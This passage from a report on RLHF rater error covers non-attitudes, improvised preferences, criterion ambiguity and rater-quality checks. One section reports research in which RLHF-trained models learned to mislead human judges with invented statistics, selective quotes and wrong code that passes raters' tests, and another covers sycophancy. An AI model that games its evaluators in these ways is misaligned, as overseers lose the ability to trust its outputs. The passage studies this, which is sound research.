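Raters who suit the role and know the subject can still give ratings that introduce errors into the reward model. A rater may have no opinion about the responses, improvise one from the wording of the task, understand the criterion differently from other raters, or be unable to tell which response is correct. The interface records a choice in every case, so the label does not show which of these happened. These problems need different remedies. Clearer instructions help when raters disagree about what "helpful" means, but not when a rater cannot follow the mathematics in either response.

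### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Political scientists found this problem in opinion polls. Philip Converse reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that when the same people answered the same political questions on separate occasions, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many of them seemed to have no stable view to measure. Researchers call answers given without a stable view non-attitudes.

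Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply research on survey responses to RLHF. People often answer questions they have no opinion on because they want to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change sharply when "I don't know" is an option. A rater who has to score every response is under similar pressure. One participant in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot responses scored by 1,500 people, rated the same exchange three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The prompt was "Hello" and the reply was "Hi there! How can I help you today?" It is hard to think of a preference that would produce all three scores.

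At best, raters without an opinion add random error, which weakens the measured preference without reversing it. But if they share a shortcut, such as picking the more confident response, they can reverse the overall result, as the raters who always chose the longer answer did in the earlier example.

### Opinions formed during the task

People also sometimes form a preference only when asked for one. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no complete ranking of their options and build a preference from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. In earlier experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic, people would choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Similar reversals might occur in RLHF, since some projects ask raters to choose between responses and others ask for a score.

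Wording also affects ratings. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, though the two mean the same thing.

Raters can improvise in the same way when they score a chatbot response. One PRISM participant scored the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, once as 87 and once as 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem either balanced or evasive, and that the score depended on which reading came to mind.

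An improvised preference still carries some information. If a rater would choose A over B in 75% of situations, the Bradley–Terry model can represent this as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference is often reasonable when the rater is weighing real considerations. They object when the choice varies with surface wording or the order of the responses, because the reward model would then learn features unrelated to quality.

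### Different readings of the same criterion

Raters may have firm opinions but be judging different qualities. Asked which response is more helpful, one rater may look for information, another for emotional support, and another for something to act on. In the egg example, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean quick chooses the single line, and one who takes it to mean thorough chooses the three paragraphs. Both may be judging carefully. Coyne's "fragmentation" has a similar effect, but in the egg example the raters can agree about their role and still understand a word differently.

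Raters may understand "helpful" differently, and asking each rater again would not reveal this, because each would give the same answer as before. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the criterion and testing whether particular questions work differently in different groups. If raters differ only in how they understand the word, a more precise question may remove much of the disagreement, but if they want different things from a chatbot, the developer has to decide how to combine their wishes.

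Even when the questions are precise, a rater's overall impression can affect the answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to check responses for ten types of error, including factual mistakes, irrelevance and self-contradiction. As an attention check, they sometimes showed raters a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the response irrelevant but didn't affect whether its statements were true, and they told raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request.

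Raters nevertheless marked these misplaced responses as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. They correctly rated the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time, so carelessness alone doesn't explain these errors. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a poor first impression and then expected to find other errors. If a developer replaces one question about quality with ten narrower ones, the ten answers may therefore all partly reflect the same overall judgment.

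### How often do raters contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to measure how inconsistently individuals rate similar prompts in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, then looked for pairs of prompts with similar lists that the same person had rated. On a scale where 1 means identical, they required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's own scores.

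By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The paper also reports that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%. The 20% and 56% figures seem to come from different pools of pairs, because an appendix using the same similarity threshold reports 43,933 PRISM pairs, 55% of them inconsistent.

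Many of these changes may have been justified. The method matched prompts, but PRISM participants were scoring responses, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, a participant may have liked one response better. The PluriHarms figure has a similar weakness. Its 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and 392 of them concern four pairs in which the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other.

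The three remaining PluriHarms pairs give a cleaner test, because the researchers judged that the two prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these 281 observations, and by more than 30 points in 17%. One rater scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, the maximum, and a reworded version at 0.

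The average scores help to separate random from systematic error. Two prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app, one mentioning a security researcher and the other a student of penetration testing. About 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points between the two prompts, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the changes nearly cancelled out. For the reactor prompts, 24% of raters changed their score by that much, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, a 15-point gap that adding raters would not close.

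Whether the gap is an error depends on whether the reactor prompts are equivalent. One refers to rapidly increasing reactivity while ignoring alarms, which sounds like sabotage, while the other refers to maximising power output, which could sound like reckless engineering. A single researcher decided which prompts matched, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree. They also ran a small survey, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave inconsistent scores to equivalent prompts.

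### What the 44 identical repeats show

For their strictest test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. This left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. They then read each case and judged what had probably gone wrong:

| Judgment | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | An accurate answer about burying a geocache scored 89 and 15 |
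| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | The answer about Kanye West scored 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 91 and 50 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges fell into the "no opinion" group. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that their categories capture something real. The evidence is weak because they assigned the categories partly by type of content, so a greeting was already likely to count as "no opinion".

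The scores may also have other explanations. PRISM participants often scored several responses side by side, so a plain greeting might earn 100 beside poor alternatives and 50 beside good ones. The researchers also selected these 44 cases because the scores differed, and they do not report how many identical repeats received similar scores, so the cases cannot show how often raters change their minds.

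These results also may not fully apply to preference comparisons, because both datasets use numerical scores. A rater who becomes more generous during the afternoon may raise every score without changing which of two responses they prefer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses can be easier than answering an abstract question, and that many RLHF tasks with clear differences in quality probably record stable preferences. They are mainly concerned about contested subjects such as harm, political neutrality and emotional support.

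### Would removing inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues also used a different measure to examine whether inconsistent raters affect the final labels. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect from grouping that person's ratings at random. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme does not help predict the person's ratings, and a lower ratio counts as more consistent.

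The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the dataset more permissive, and that treating all raters alike would bias a reward model toward permissiveness.

However, this ratio can penalise careful judgment. Suppose two people rate five prompts about cruelty to animals, ranging from mild to sadistic. One scores them all between 95 and 100, while the other gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 in order of severity. If their other ratings vary equally, the second person has the higher ratio and counts as less consistent, even though they draw finer distinctions and might give the same scores again a week later. The second person's average is also much lower, so part of the 13-point difference could come from how the ratio works rather than unstable opinions.

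The researchers then simulated small rating projects by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

The appendix reports that 17 labels flipped when all five raters came from the more consistent half and 11 flipped when they came from the less consistent half, but it does not give the total number of prompts. The 17 flips would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts, and all 28 would be 18.6% of about 150. If there were 150 prompts, removing the less consistent raters changed about 11% of labels.

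Even the lower figure would matter to a developer, but it is not evidence that the new labels are better. There is no independent standard for whether a borderline prompt is harmful, and filtering may remove people with lenient views as well as people with no views. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they describe its effect on performance as an open question. They also found that age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so a developer could not easily screen raters for it when hiring.

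Ghafouri and colleagues argue that rating errors with different causes need different treatment. In their view, a developer should discard a rating with no opinion behind it, but should rewrite the question if raters understood it differently. This is their answer to the objection that better statistical models could correct for these errors without any new theory of opinions, by estimating how reliable each rater is or how much each prompt tends to divide people. They add that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean towards leniency.

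The reply has some merit, because a model that gives a rater zero weight on greetings has effectively discarded those ratings. A model could also include a term for wording if someone had recorded which prompts were equivalent. But neither a noise model nor a test for missing opinions can work from a single rating per person and item, since a real preference and a random answer can produce the same label. Whichever name they gave the method, developers would need to ask some questions more than once or in more than one form.

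### What raters reward when they cannot check the facts

A rater may understand the question and want to answer it correctly, but still be unable to judge the responses. Checking a factual claim takes more effort than noticing that a response sounds knowledgeable, so raters can reward responses for sounding accurate rather than being accurate. The best-known studies of this problem date from 2019 to 2024 and used models that are now old, but the human habits they describe would not disappear with a better model.

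Confidence is one such sign. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers scored the responses for quality, another looked for errors, and a third judged how assertive they were. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, especially in assertive responses. The gap narrowed for cautious responses, which crowdworkers thought contained more errors than ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious responses, apparently because these were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' labels are a reasonable benchmark but not an independent one, because the researchers knew what they were testing for.

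Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Good responses may sound more confident, so this doesn't prove that raters were rewarding confidence. The difference in missed errors is better evidence because it compares raters' judgments with an estimate of the facts. In a separate analysis, factual errors affected quality scores much less than refusals to answer did. A confident wrong answer could therefore score well because raters either missed the error or gave it little weight.

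Raters also tend to reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary, that responses matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred. When raters write their own prompts, an agreeable response agrees with the person scoring it, who may sincerely find it better argued. As with a preference for long answers, whether this counts as an error depends on the developer's target.

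Raters can also take a shortcut when judging copied text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used 60,000 comparisons to train models to summarise articles. The models learned to copy whole sentences and skip irrelevant opening passages. Raters liked the results, but the researchers suspected that the models were exploiting the raters' reliance on simple rules of thumb. A copied sentence is usually faithful to its source, so it is a safe choice for a rater in a hurry, but a summary made of accurate sentences can still miss the point of the article.

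### Wrong answers that persuade

These habits become more serious when a model learns to cater to them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people could still recognise a model's wrong answers after RLHF. They used two tasks for which correct answers were available. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

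For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on a reward learned from people's judgments of such arguments, and another on a reward learned from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. People typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

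They then hired 35 people with reading or writing experience and 10 students with programming experience. Each person judged responses without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after RLHF, and earned more for correct judgments. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

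| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters approved more of the models' responses after training, but the responses were barely more likely to be correct. In the first row, raters did worse than chance, so collecting more votes could have made the labels worse.

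Several checks make simpler explanations less likely. Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes when judging the model's output after it was trained, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. Raters did not try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

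The raters' explanations show why they accepted wrong answers. Before training, the reading model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and used plausible invented statistics or selective quotations from the passage. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read after training, so raters relied more on their own tests. Its incorrect programs could pass all three to five of these tests, whereas before training they usually failed the first one.

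Raters worked under difficult conditions. They had three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words, which would take an ordinary reader around fifteen minutes. The wrong option was also the one that had fooled the most people in the original dataset. Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different ability. More time or help with checking might reduce the errors considerably, but they note that people who rate chatbots online may spend only about a minute on a comparison.

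The models were also small by today's standards, with 7 billion parameters each. A stronger model would get fewer of these questions wrong, but it might defend its wrong answers more skilfully. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger. It does show why a developer cannot assume that fresh ratings collected after each round of training will correct the old mistakes. The responses may have become harder to judge.

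### Could stress change what raters reward?

Most of these causes concern the task or the response, but the rater's condition might matter as well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that prolonged stress makes raters favour responses that offer immediate comfort, strong validation and little redirection towards practical help. The same person might then judge the same response differently after weeks of reading about abuse or suicide, because they would be forming a preference on the spot, based partly on their mood.

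Psychological strain could cause raters to make mistakes. They might read disturbing prompts while comparing responses, or arrive already strained from other work, such as labelling violent content for the same company. There is good evidence of strain among content moderators but much less about people who compare chatbot responses, and public sources do not show how often the same workers do both jobs.

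The paper contains no rating data. Its most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing material. Checking this would require records of who rated what and when, which companies rarely publish. It would count against the hypothesis if preferences stayed stable over time, after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions.

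Outsiders can examine only the finished models, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose testing them with 200 prompts, divided equally between traumatic events, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. They would measure features such as how early a response offers validation and how much it offers compared with practical suggestions. If strained raters had shaped the model, these features should be strong on prompts about distress and close to normal on neutral ones. A company that wanted a warm chatbot might produce a more even pattern, but it could also have chosen to train for extra warmth in a crisis.

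The planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available language model. It can test whether the measurements are reliable, but not whether stress affects raters, because another language model, GPT-4o, supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons. Testing the effect on people would require either companies' rating records or an experiment comparing raters under neutral and stressful conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that such an experiment would need ethical review because it could retraumatise participants.

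## How is rater quality checked, and what do the checks miss?

A label does not show how carefully the rater chose it, so developers check raters indirectly. They compare a rater's choices with known answers, other people's choices, or the rater's own earlier choices, and they monitor how the rater works. Errors that many raters share are the hardest for these checks to catch.

### Entry tests

Most developers start by testing applicants, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, ran a stricter test to find people who could judge article summaries. They recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and admitted only workers with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

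Each of the 200 applicants judged three summaries on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the summary was faithful to the article. One summary came with an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. 62 applicants failed it despite their excellent records. Only 26 made at most one mistake in the 18 judgments, which someone guessing every answer would do about 7 times in 100,000. Those 26 could go on to an endurance test of ten longer tasks, about an hour's work, and 12 finished it. The procedure cost $514, or about $43 for each person recruited.

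The recruits agreed with each other far more than unscreened workers did. On a new task, eight recruits reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.534, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The 276 workers who had not taken the tests reached 0.080. But when Zhang and colleagues compared the recruits' scores with those of experts on a sample of 50 questions, the correlation was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.61 to 0.65. That interval is too wide to show whether the screening selected accurate raters.

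Entry tests also measure how people work while they are trying to get the job. One worker made at most one mistake on the first test, then submitted most of the endurance tasks faster than Zhang and colleagues thought a person could read the articles. This worker still made the final list because the endurance test only required people to finish.

### Gold questions

Developers check raters after hiring them by mixing gold questions, which are tasks with known answers, into the ordinary work. These can catch raters who guess, but a short test is unreliable. If a developer inserts ten two-way comparisons and requires eight correct answers, a rater who guesses passes 5.5% of the time, while a rater who is right 85% of the time fails 18% of the time. If one rater in ten guesses and the rest are right 85% of the time, 63% of those who fail are good raters.

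Using more gold questions makes the test more accurate. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 30, the guesser passes about 0.1% of the time and the good rater fails 3% of the time. But if gold questions make up a tenth of the work, each rater has to complete 400 tasks before the developer can judge them.

A rater with a bad habit can pass a test made of gold questions when the habit gives the right answers. If the better response is also the longer one in eight of the ten gold questions, a rater who always picks the longer response passes. Including good short responses and bad long ones can catch this rater, but the developer will only know to include them after thinking of length as a possible shortcut.

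Preference data also contains few questions with a certain answer. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe a comparison between two passable accounts of the history of the bed. Either choice is reasonable, so a rater's choice doesn't show whether they were paying attention. They argue that gold questions should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work, and they propose finding them by selecting comparisons on which an existing reward model is very confident. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the recorded label in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons it was most confident about. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, because raters can learn to recognise a small set.

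In a test of the idea, 90 people recruited through Prolific each chose the safer response in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. For half the participants, the gold questions looked like any other comparison. For the other half, they included an extra line saying which response to select. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment for answering both gold questions correctly. With the disguised questions, people who passed were right on 92.2% of the other comparisons, and people who failed were right on 81.1%. With the labelled questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

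The disguised questions therefore separated the two groups by 11 points instead of 7. The difference is in the expected direction, but each person answered only seven other comparisons. If two thirds of the people in each half passed, the standard error would be about 4 points for each gap and nearly 6 for the difference between them, so chance could easily account for the 4-point advantage. To pass one of the labelled questions, raters also had to follow an instruction to select a response that explained how to humiliate a former partner online, although their task was to choose the safer response.

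A rater can pass these gold questions and still fail at the difficult part of the job, because the comparisons on which a reward model is most certain are easy ones. The people whom Wen and colleagues' trained models misled were making an effort, and would probably have answered easy gold questions correctly. The method is also somewhat circular, because if the reward model learned a bias from earlier raters, its most confident comparisons may favour new raters who share it.

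### Agreement with the researchers

OpenAI's early project on summarising text had produced models that raters liked but researchers did not. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to fix this by training raters to judge summaries as the researchers did. Their account of the process is still one of the most detailed from any developer.

The researchers themselves first compared many summaries of Reddit posts. They then hired a few raters, discussed disagreements with them, and wrote instructions for a larger group. New raters completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who met minimum standards for speed and agreement.

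During the main work, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. They then marked their preference on a nine-point confidence scale. Usually one rater judged each comparison, but 10% to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement and show raters where they differed from others. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers. They paid by the hour, so raters did not earn more by rushing.

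The agreement rates varied with the people and the material:

| Who agreed with whom | Comparisons | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with researchers | Summaries from one early model | 77% (±2) |
| Researchers with each other | Summaries from the same early model | 73% (±4) |
| Raters with researchers | Training data, estimated | 73% (±3) |
| Raters with each other | Training data | 72% |
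| Researchers with each other | Hardest comparisons | About 65% |
| Researchers with each other | Easiest comparisons | About 80% |
| Researchers with each other | Comparisons they had discussed | About 95% |

Raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Stiennon and colleagues wanted this result because they defined a good summary by their own judgment. The 95% figure is harder to interpret, because discussion may have helped researchers notice things they had overlooked, or they may simply have persuaded each other.

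Checking raters' answers against researchers' answers identifies raters who misunderstand the instructions, whom gold questions with obvious answers would miss. It cannot detect mistakes that the researchers also make, and it penalizes raters who are right where the researchers are wrong.

### What a vote of three reveals

Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer from three raters when enough raters had judged the same comparison. This raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers were always right and each rater were independently right 72% of the time, a vote of three would have reached 0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28, or 81%, four points higher than the observed figure.

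The researchers may also have made mistakes. If two researchers agree 73% of the time and each errs independently, each is right about 84% of the time. Raters who match such a researcher 72% of the time must be right about 82% of the time. A majority vote of three such raters would be right 92% of the time. It would match an individual researcher only 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%, because the researcher would often be wrong when the two disagreed.

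Alternatively, raters may have made the same mistakes. Suppose the researchers were always right, and raters were right 85% of the time on four fifths of the comparisons but only 20% of the time on the rest, where something misled most of them. A single rater would again match the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority vote of three would do so 77% of the time.

Both explanations also predict that raters would agree with each other 71% to 73% of the time, so the observed 72% doesn't separate them. If the researchers' labels are noisy, larger votes keep getting closer to the truth, although measured agreement with one researcher levels off at 84%. If raters share mistakes, larger votes approach 80% accuracy and stay wrong on the misleading fifth of comparisons. A developer could test which explanation is right by collecting many more votes on a few hundred comparisons and having several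 researchers discuss each one before settling on an answer.

### Agreement among raters

Comparing raters with each other needs no answer key, which makes it the easiest check to run at scale. A raw agreement rate can mislead, though, because raters sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement rate in the summarisation project was 72%. If two raters each pick the first response half the time, they would agree on 50% of comparisons by chance, and kappa is 0.22 / 0.50 = 0.44. If each picks the first response 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and kappa is only 0.04 / 0.32 = 0.125. The low value might mean that both raters favour whichever response appears first. But kappa would be just as low for two sensible raters if the developer always showed the newest model's response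 first and it really was better 80% of the time. Shuffling the order of responses distinguishes the two cases.

Kappa compares two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters and allows for missing ratings. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For scores on a scale, researchers often use versions of both measures that count a gap of four points more heavily than a gap of one.

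Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, doesn't remove agreement that comes from shared habits. For example, two raters who always choose the longer response agree every time, and if the order of the responses is shuffled, their kappa is 1, the maximum.

Efforts to raise agreement can create such habits. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, formed six pairs of researchers and asked each pair to write instructions for judging chatbot replies. All pairs received the same short definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. They rated 50 replies separately, discussed disagreements for up to half an hour, and rated more. Two pairs also had to keep rating the same 50 replies until their average kappa reached 0.7, and then do the same with a fresh set.

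Both of those pairs reached the threshold, but they invented different rules. One judged information content by how specific a reply was, while the other considered its length and whether it was true. Agreement was higher within each pair than between the pairs. Lee and colleagues compare this to common law, in which each country builds up its own precedents. The pairs also agreed less on new replies, which suggests that their rules, or their memory of earlier discussions, did not fully transfer.

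The instructions had similar effects on crowdworkers. On humanlikeness, the average kappa was 0.19 among people using one pair's instructions and 0.30 among people using the other's, but only 0.09 between the two groups. On appropriateness, it was 0.37 and 0.58 within the groups and 0.37 between them, so the different instructions produced more similar ratings on that criterion. The study involved only 12 researchers, all among its authors, and agreement among the crowdworkers was often low even within a group. It still shows that a team can work honestly towards a kappa of 0.7 and end up measuring something different from what another careful team measures.

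High agreement is good evidence of quality when raters had a real chance to disagree. They should work separately on items nobody has discussed with them, and a separate group recruited and trained by someone else should reach the same answers. For factual questions, a sample of those answers should also prove correct when checked. If the developer hired raters for agreeing, coached them until they agreed more, and removed those who still disagreed, high agreement shows only that the pool is uniform. That may be enough for a developer who wants its own judgment applied consistently, but it is little evidence that the ratings are factually correct or reflect public opinion.

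### Estimating each rater's error rate

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to weigh raters without an answer key in 1979, for cases in which several clinicians had recorded details about the same patients. The Dawid–Skene method estimates the answers and the raters' reliability together:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their labels with the provisional answers. The method does this separately for each possible answer, so it can distinguish someone who calls too many responses harmful from someone who calls too few harmful.
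3. Estimate the answers again, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The reliable rater chooses A and the others choose B, so a majority vote picks B. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the reliable rater's choice makes the odds 9 to 1 for A. Each of the other two choices divides those odds by 1.5, which leaves 4 to 1, so the method gives A an 80% chance of being correct.

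This calculation assumes that each item has one correct answer and that raters make mistakes independently. When raters share a mistake, the method can make the result worse. Suppose seven of ten raters always choose the longer response, the other three judge perfectly, and the longer response is better half the time. The majority vote always picks the longer response, so the method estimates that the seven are always right. The three good raters match the majority vote only half the time, as they would by guessing, so the method gives their votes no weight.

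Zhang and colleagues tried a related method, MACE, which estimates each worker's competence and discards the ratings of those below a threshold. Among the unscreened workers, a threshold of 0.5 kept 19% and raised alpha from 0.080 to 0.380. A threshold of 0.7 raised it to 0.754 but left 12 of the 30 tasks with no ratings. The correlation with experts was 0.10, again with an interval too wide to show whether the remaining ratings were accurate.

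### Repeated items

Asking raters to judge the same comparison twice is useful when people legitimately disagree, because it checks each rater against their own earlier answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare this method with expert audits in *How Humans Help LLMs*. They model a rater as careful on a share η of comparisons and guessing on the rest, and ask how many checked items a developer needs to estimate η.

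Auditing a rater against an expert works poorly when comparisons are close. Suppose every careful person, including the expert, has a 70% chance of choosing A on each comparison. A careful rater then agrees with the expert 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, and a rater who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons agrees 56.4% of the time. The developer would have to audit nearly 4,000 of a rater's comparisons before that gap was twice its standard error.

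Real datasets also contain easier comparisons, so the requirement is usually smaller. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how well the best possible audit would perform on four preference datasets. On three of them, it needed about 100 to 500 comparisons per rater to make errors reasonably rare. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the developer wants a weekly check, it could reasonably pay the experts to do the rating instead, though it would then need a way to check their work.

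For a repeated item, the model gives:

P(same answer twice) = ½ + ½ × η × (1 − δ)

Here δ is the share of comparisons on which even a careful rater would answer at random the second time. If δ is 0.1, a careful rater repeats 95% of their answers, and one who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons repeats 86%. With about 60 repeated comparisons, this 9-point gap would be twice its standard error.

The advantage depends on careful raters having stable preferences. A careful rater with a δ of 0.2 repeats 90% of their answers, and so does a rater with perfectly stable preferences who guesses on a fifth of the items. The developer can't tell these two raters apart using repeated questions alone. Liu, Wang and colleagues expect δ to be small for careful people, but research on opinions that people form during the task suggests it may be large for subjects such as political balance or emotional support.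 If so, dismissing inconsistent raters would remove people who found a question hard along with people who weren't trying.

Raters can also pass a repeated-item check by using a consistent shortcut, such as always choosing the longer response, the more confident one or the one that agrees with the user. Reversing the order of the responses on the second showing exposes raters who always pick the first, and a long delay between showings makes it harder to answer from memory.

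### Control comparisons, time logs and written reasons

A rater pool can change over a long project as people join, leave and gain practice. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues included the same kind of control comparison in most batches, between a summary from an early model and one the Reddit user had written. They found that raters preferred each source at a roughly constant rate.

The number of control comparisons in each batch limits what this check can detect. If a batch contains 200 of them and raters prefer one source 60% of the time, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, or 5 points for the difference between two batches, so a sudden 5-point shift would be hard to distinguish from chance. The check also cannot detect a bias that was present from the start or one that affects only newer responses. For example, raters might increasingly favor a persuasive style that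 the latest policy has learned while judging the older summaries as before.

Researchers can use time logs to identify people who answer too quickly to have read the material. After Zhang and colleagues removed the worker who had rushed through the endurance test, alpha among the remaining recruits rose from 0.396 to 0.454. They then filtered the unscreened workers, keeping only those who spent longer than the estimated reading time and completed at least three tasks. This left only 25 of the 276, yet alpha hardly changed. Evidently, workers could spend enough time on a task without understanding it. The time limit was also crude because it assumed a reading speed of 130 words per minute, and many people read silently at nearly twice that speed.

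Some developers ask raters to explain their choices, as NVIDIA did for one of its HelpSteer datasets of openly available human ratings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the explanations and found that 90.1% mentioned factors close to the qualities in the guidelines, such as helpfulness and correctness. Only 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned factors related to sycophancy. The paper presents this as a sign that its instructions to focus on substance worked. But raters who have just read those instructions know which reasons sound acceptable, and people swayed by a confident tone may believe they chose the more accurate response. Written explanations are therefore more useful for finding misunderstandings that raters state openly than for finding influences they don't notice.

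### Raters who hand the work to an AI

Raters can also paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. The study was small and covered only a writing task, and chatbots have since become much more capable and common. Preference comparisons are harder to check because the rater submits only a click, so there is no text to classify.

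The usual checks may favour raters who secretly copy a chatbot's answers. A good chatbot would answer most gold questions correctly, especially those that a reward model had selected for being clear. It would often repeat its verdict on a duplicated item, and two raters who consulted the same chatbot would tend to agree. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison with experts, GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.83 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.96), compared with 0.03 for their screened workers. A developer who selected workers for agreement with those experts could end up preferring ones who secretly copied GPT-4.

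Logs of pasting, window switching and response times can give some warning that a rater is using a chatbot, although the rater can use a second device. Forbidding pasted text helps with written explanations but doesn't stop a rater from copying a chatbot's verdict from another screen. The harm depends on what the developer wants from raters. If it wants to know which program is correct, an AI-assisted rater may be more accurate than an unaided one. If it wants to know what people prefer, it gets the chatbot's opinion instead of the rater's, and raters who use the same chatbot will share its mistakes.

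### Paying for accuracy

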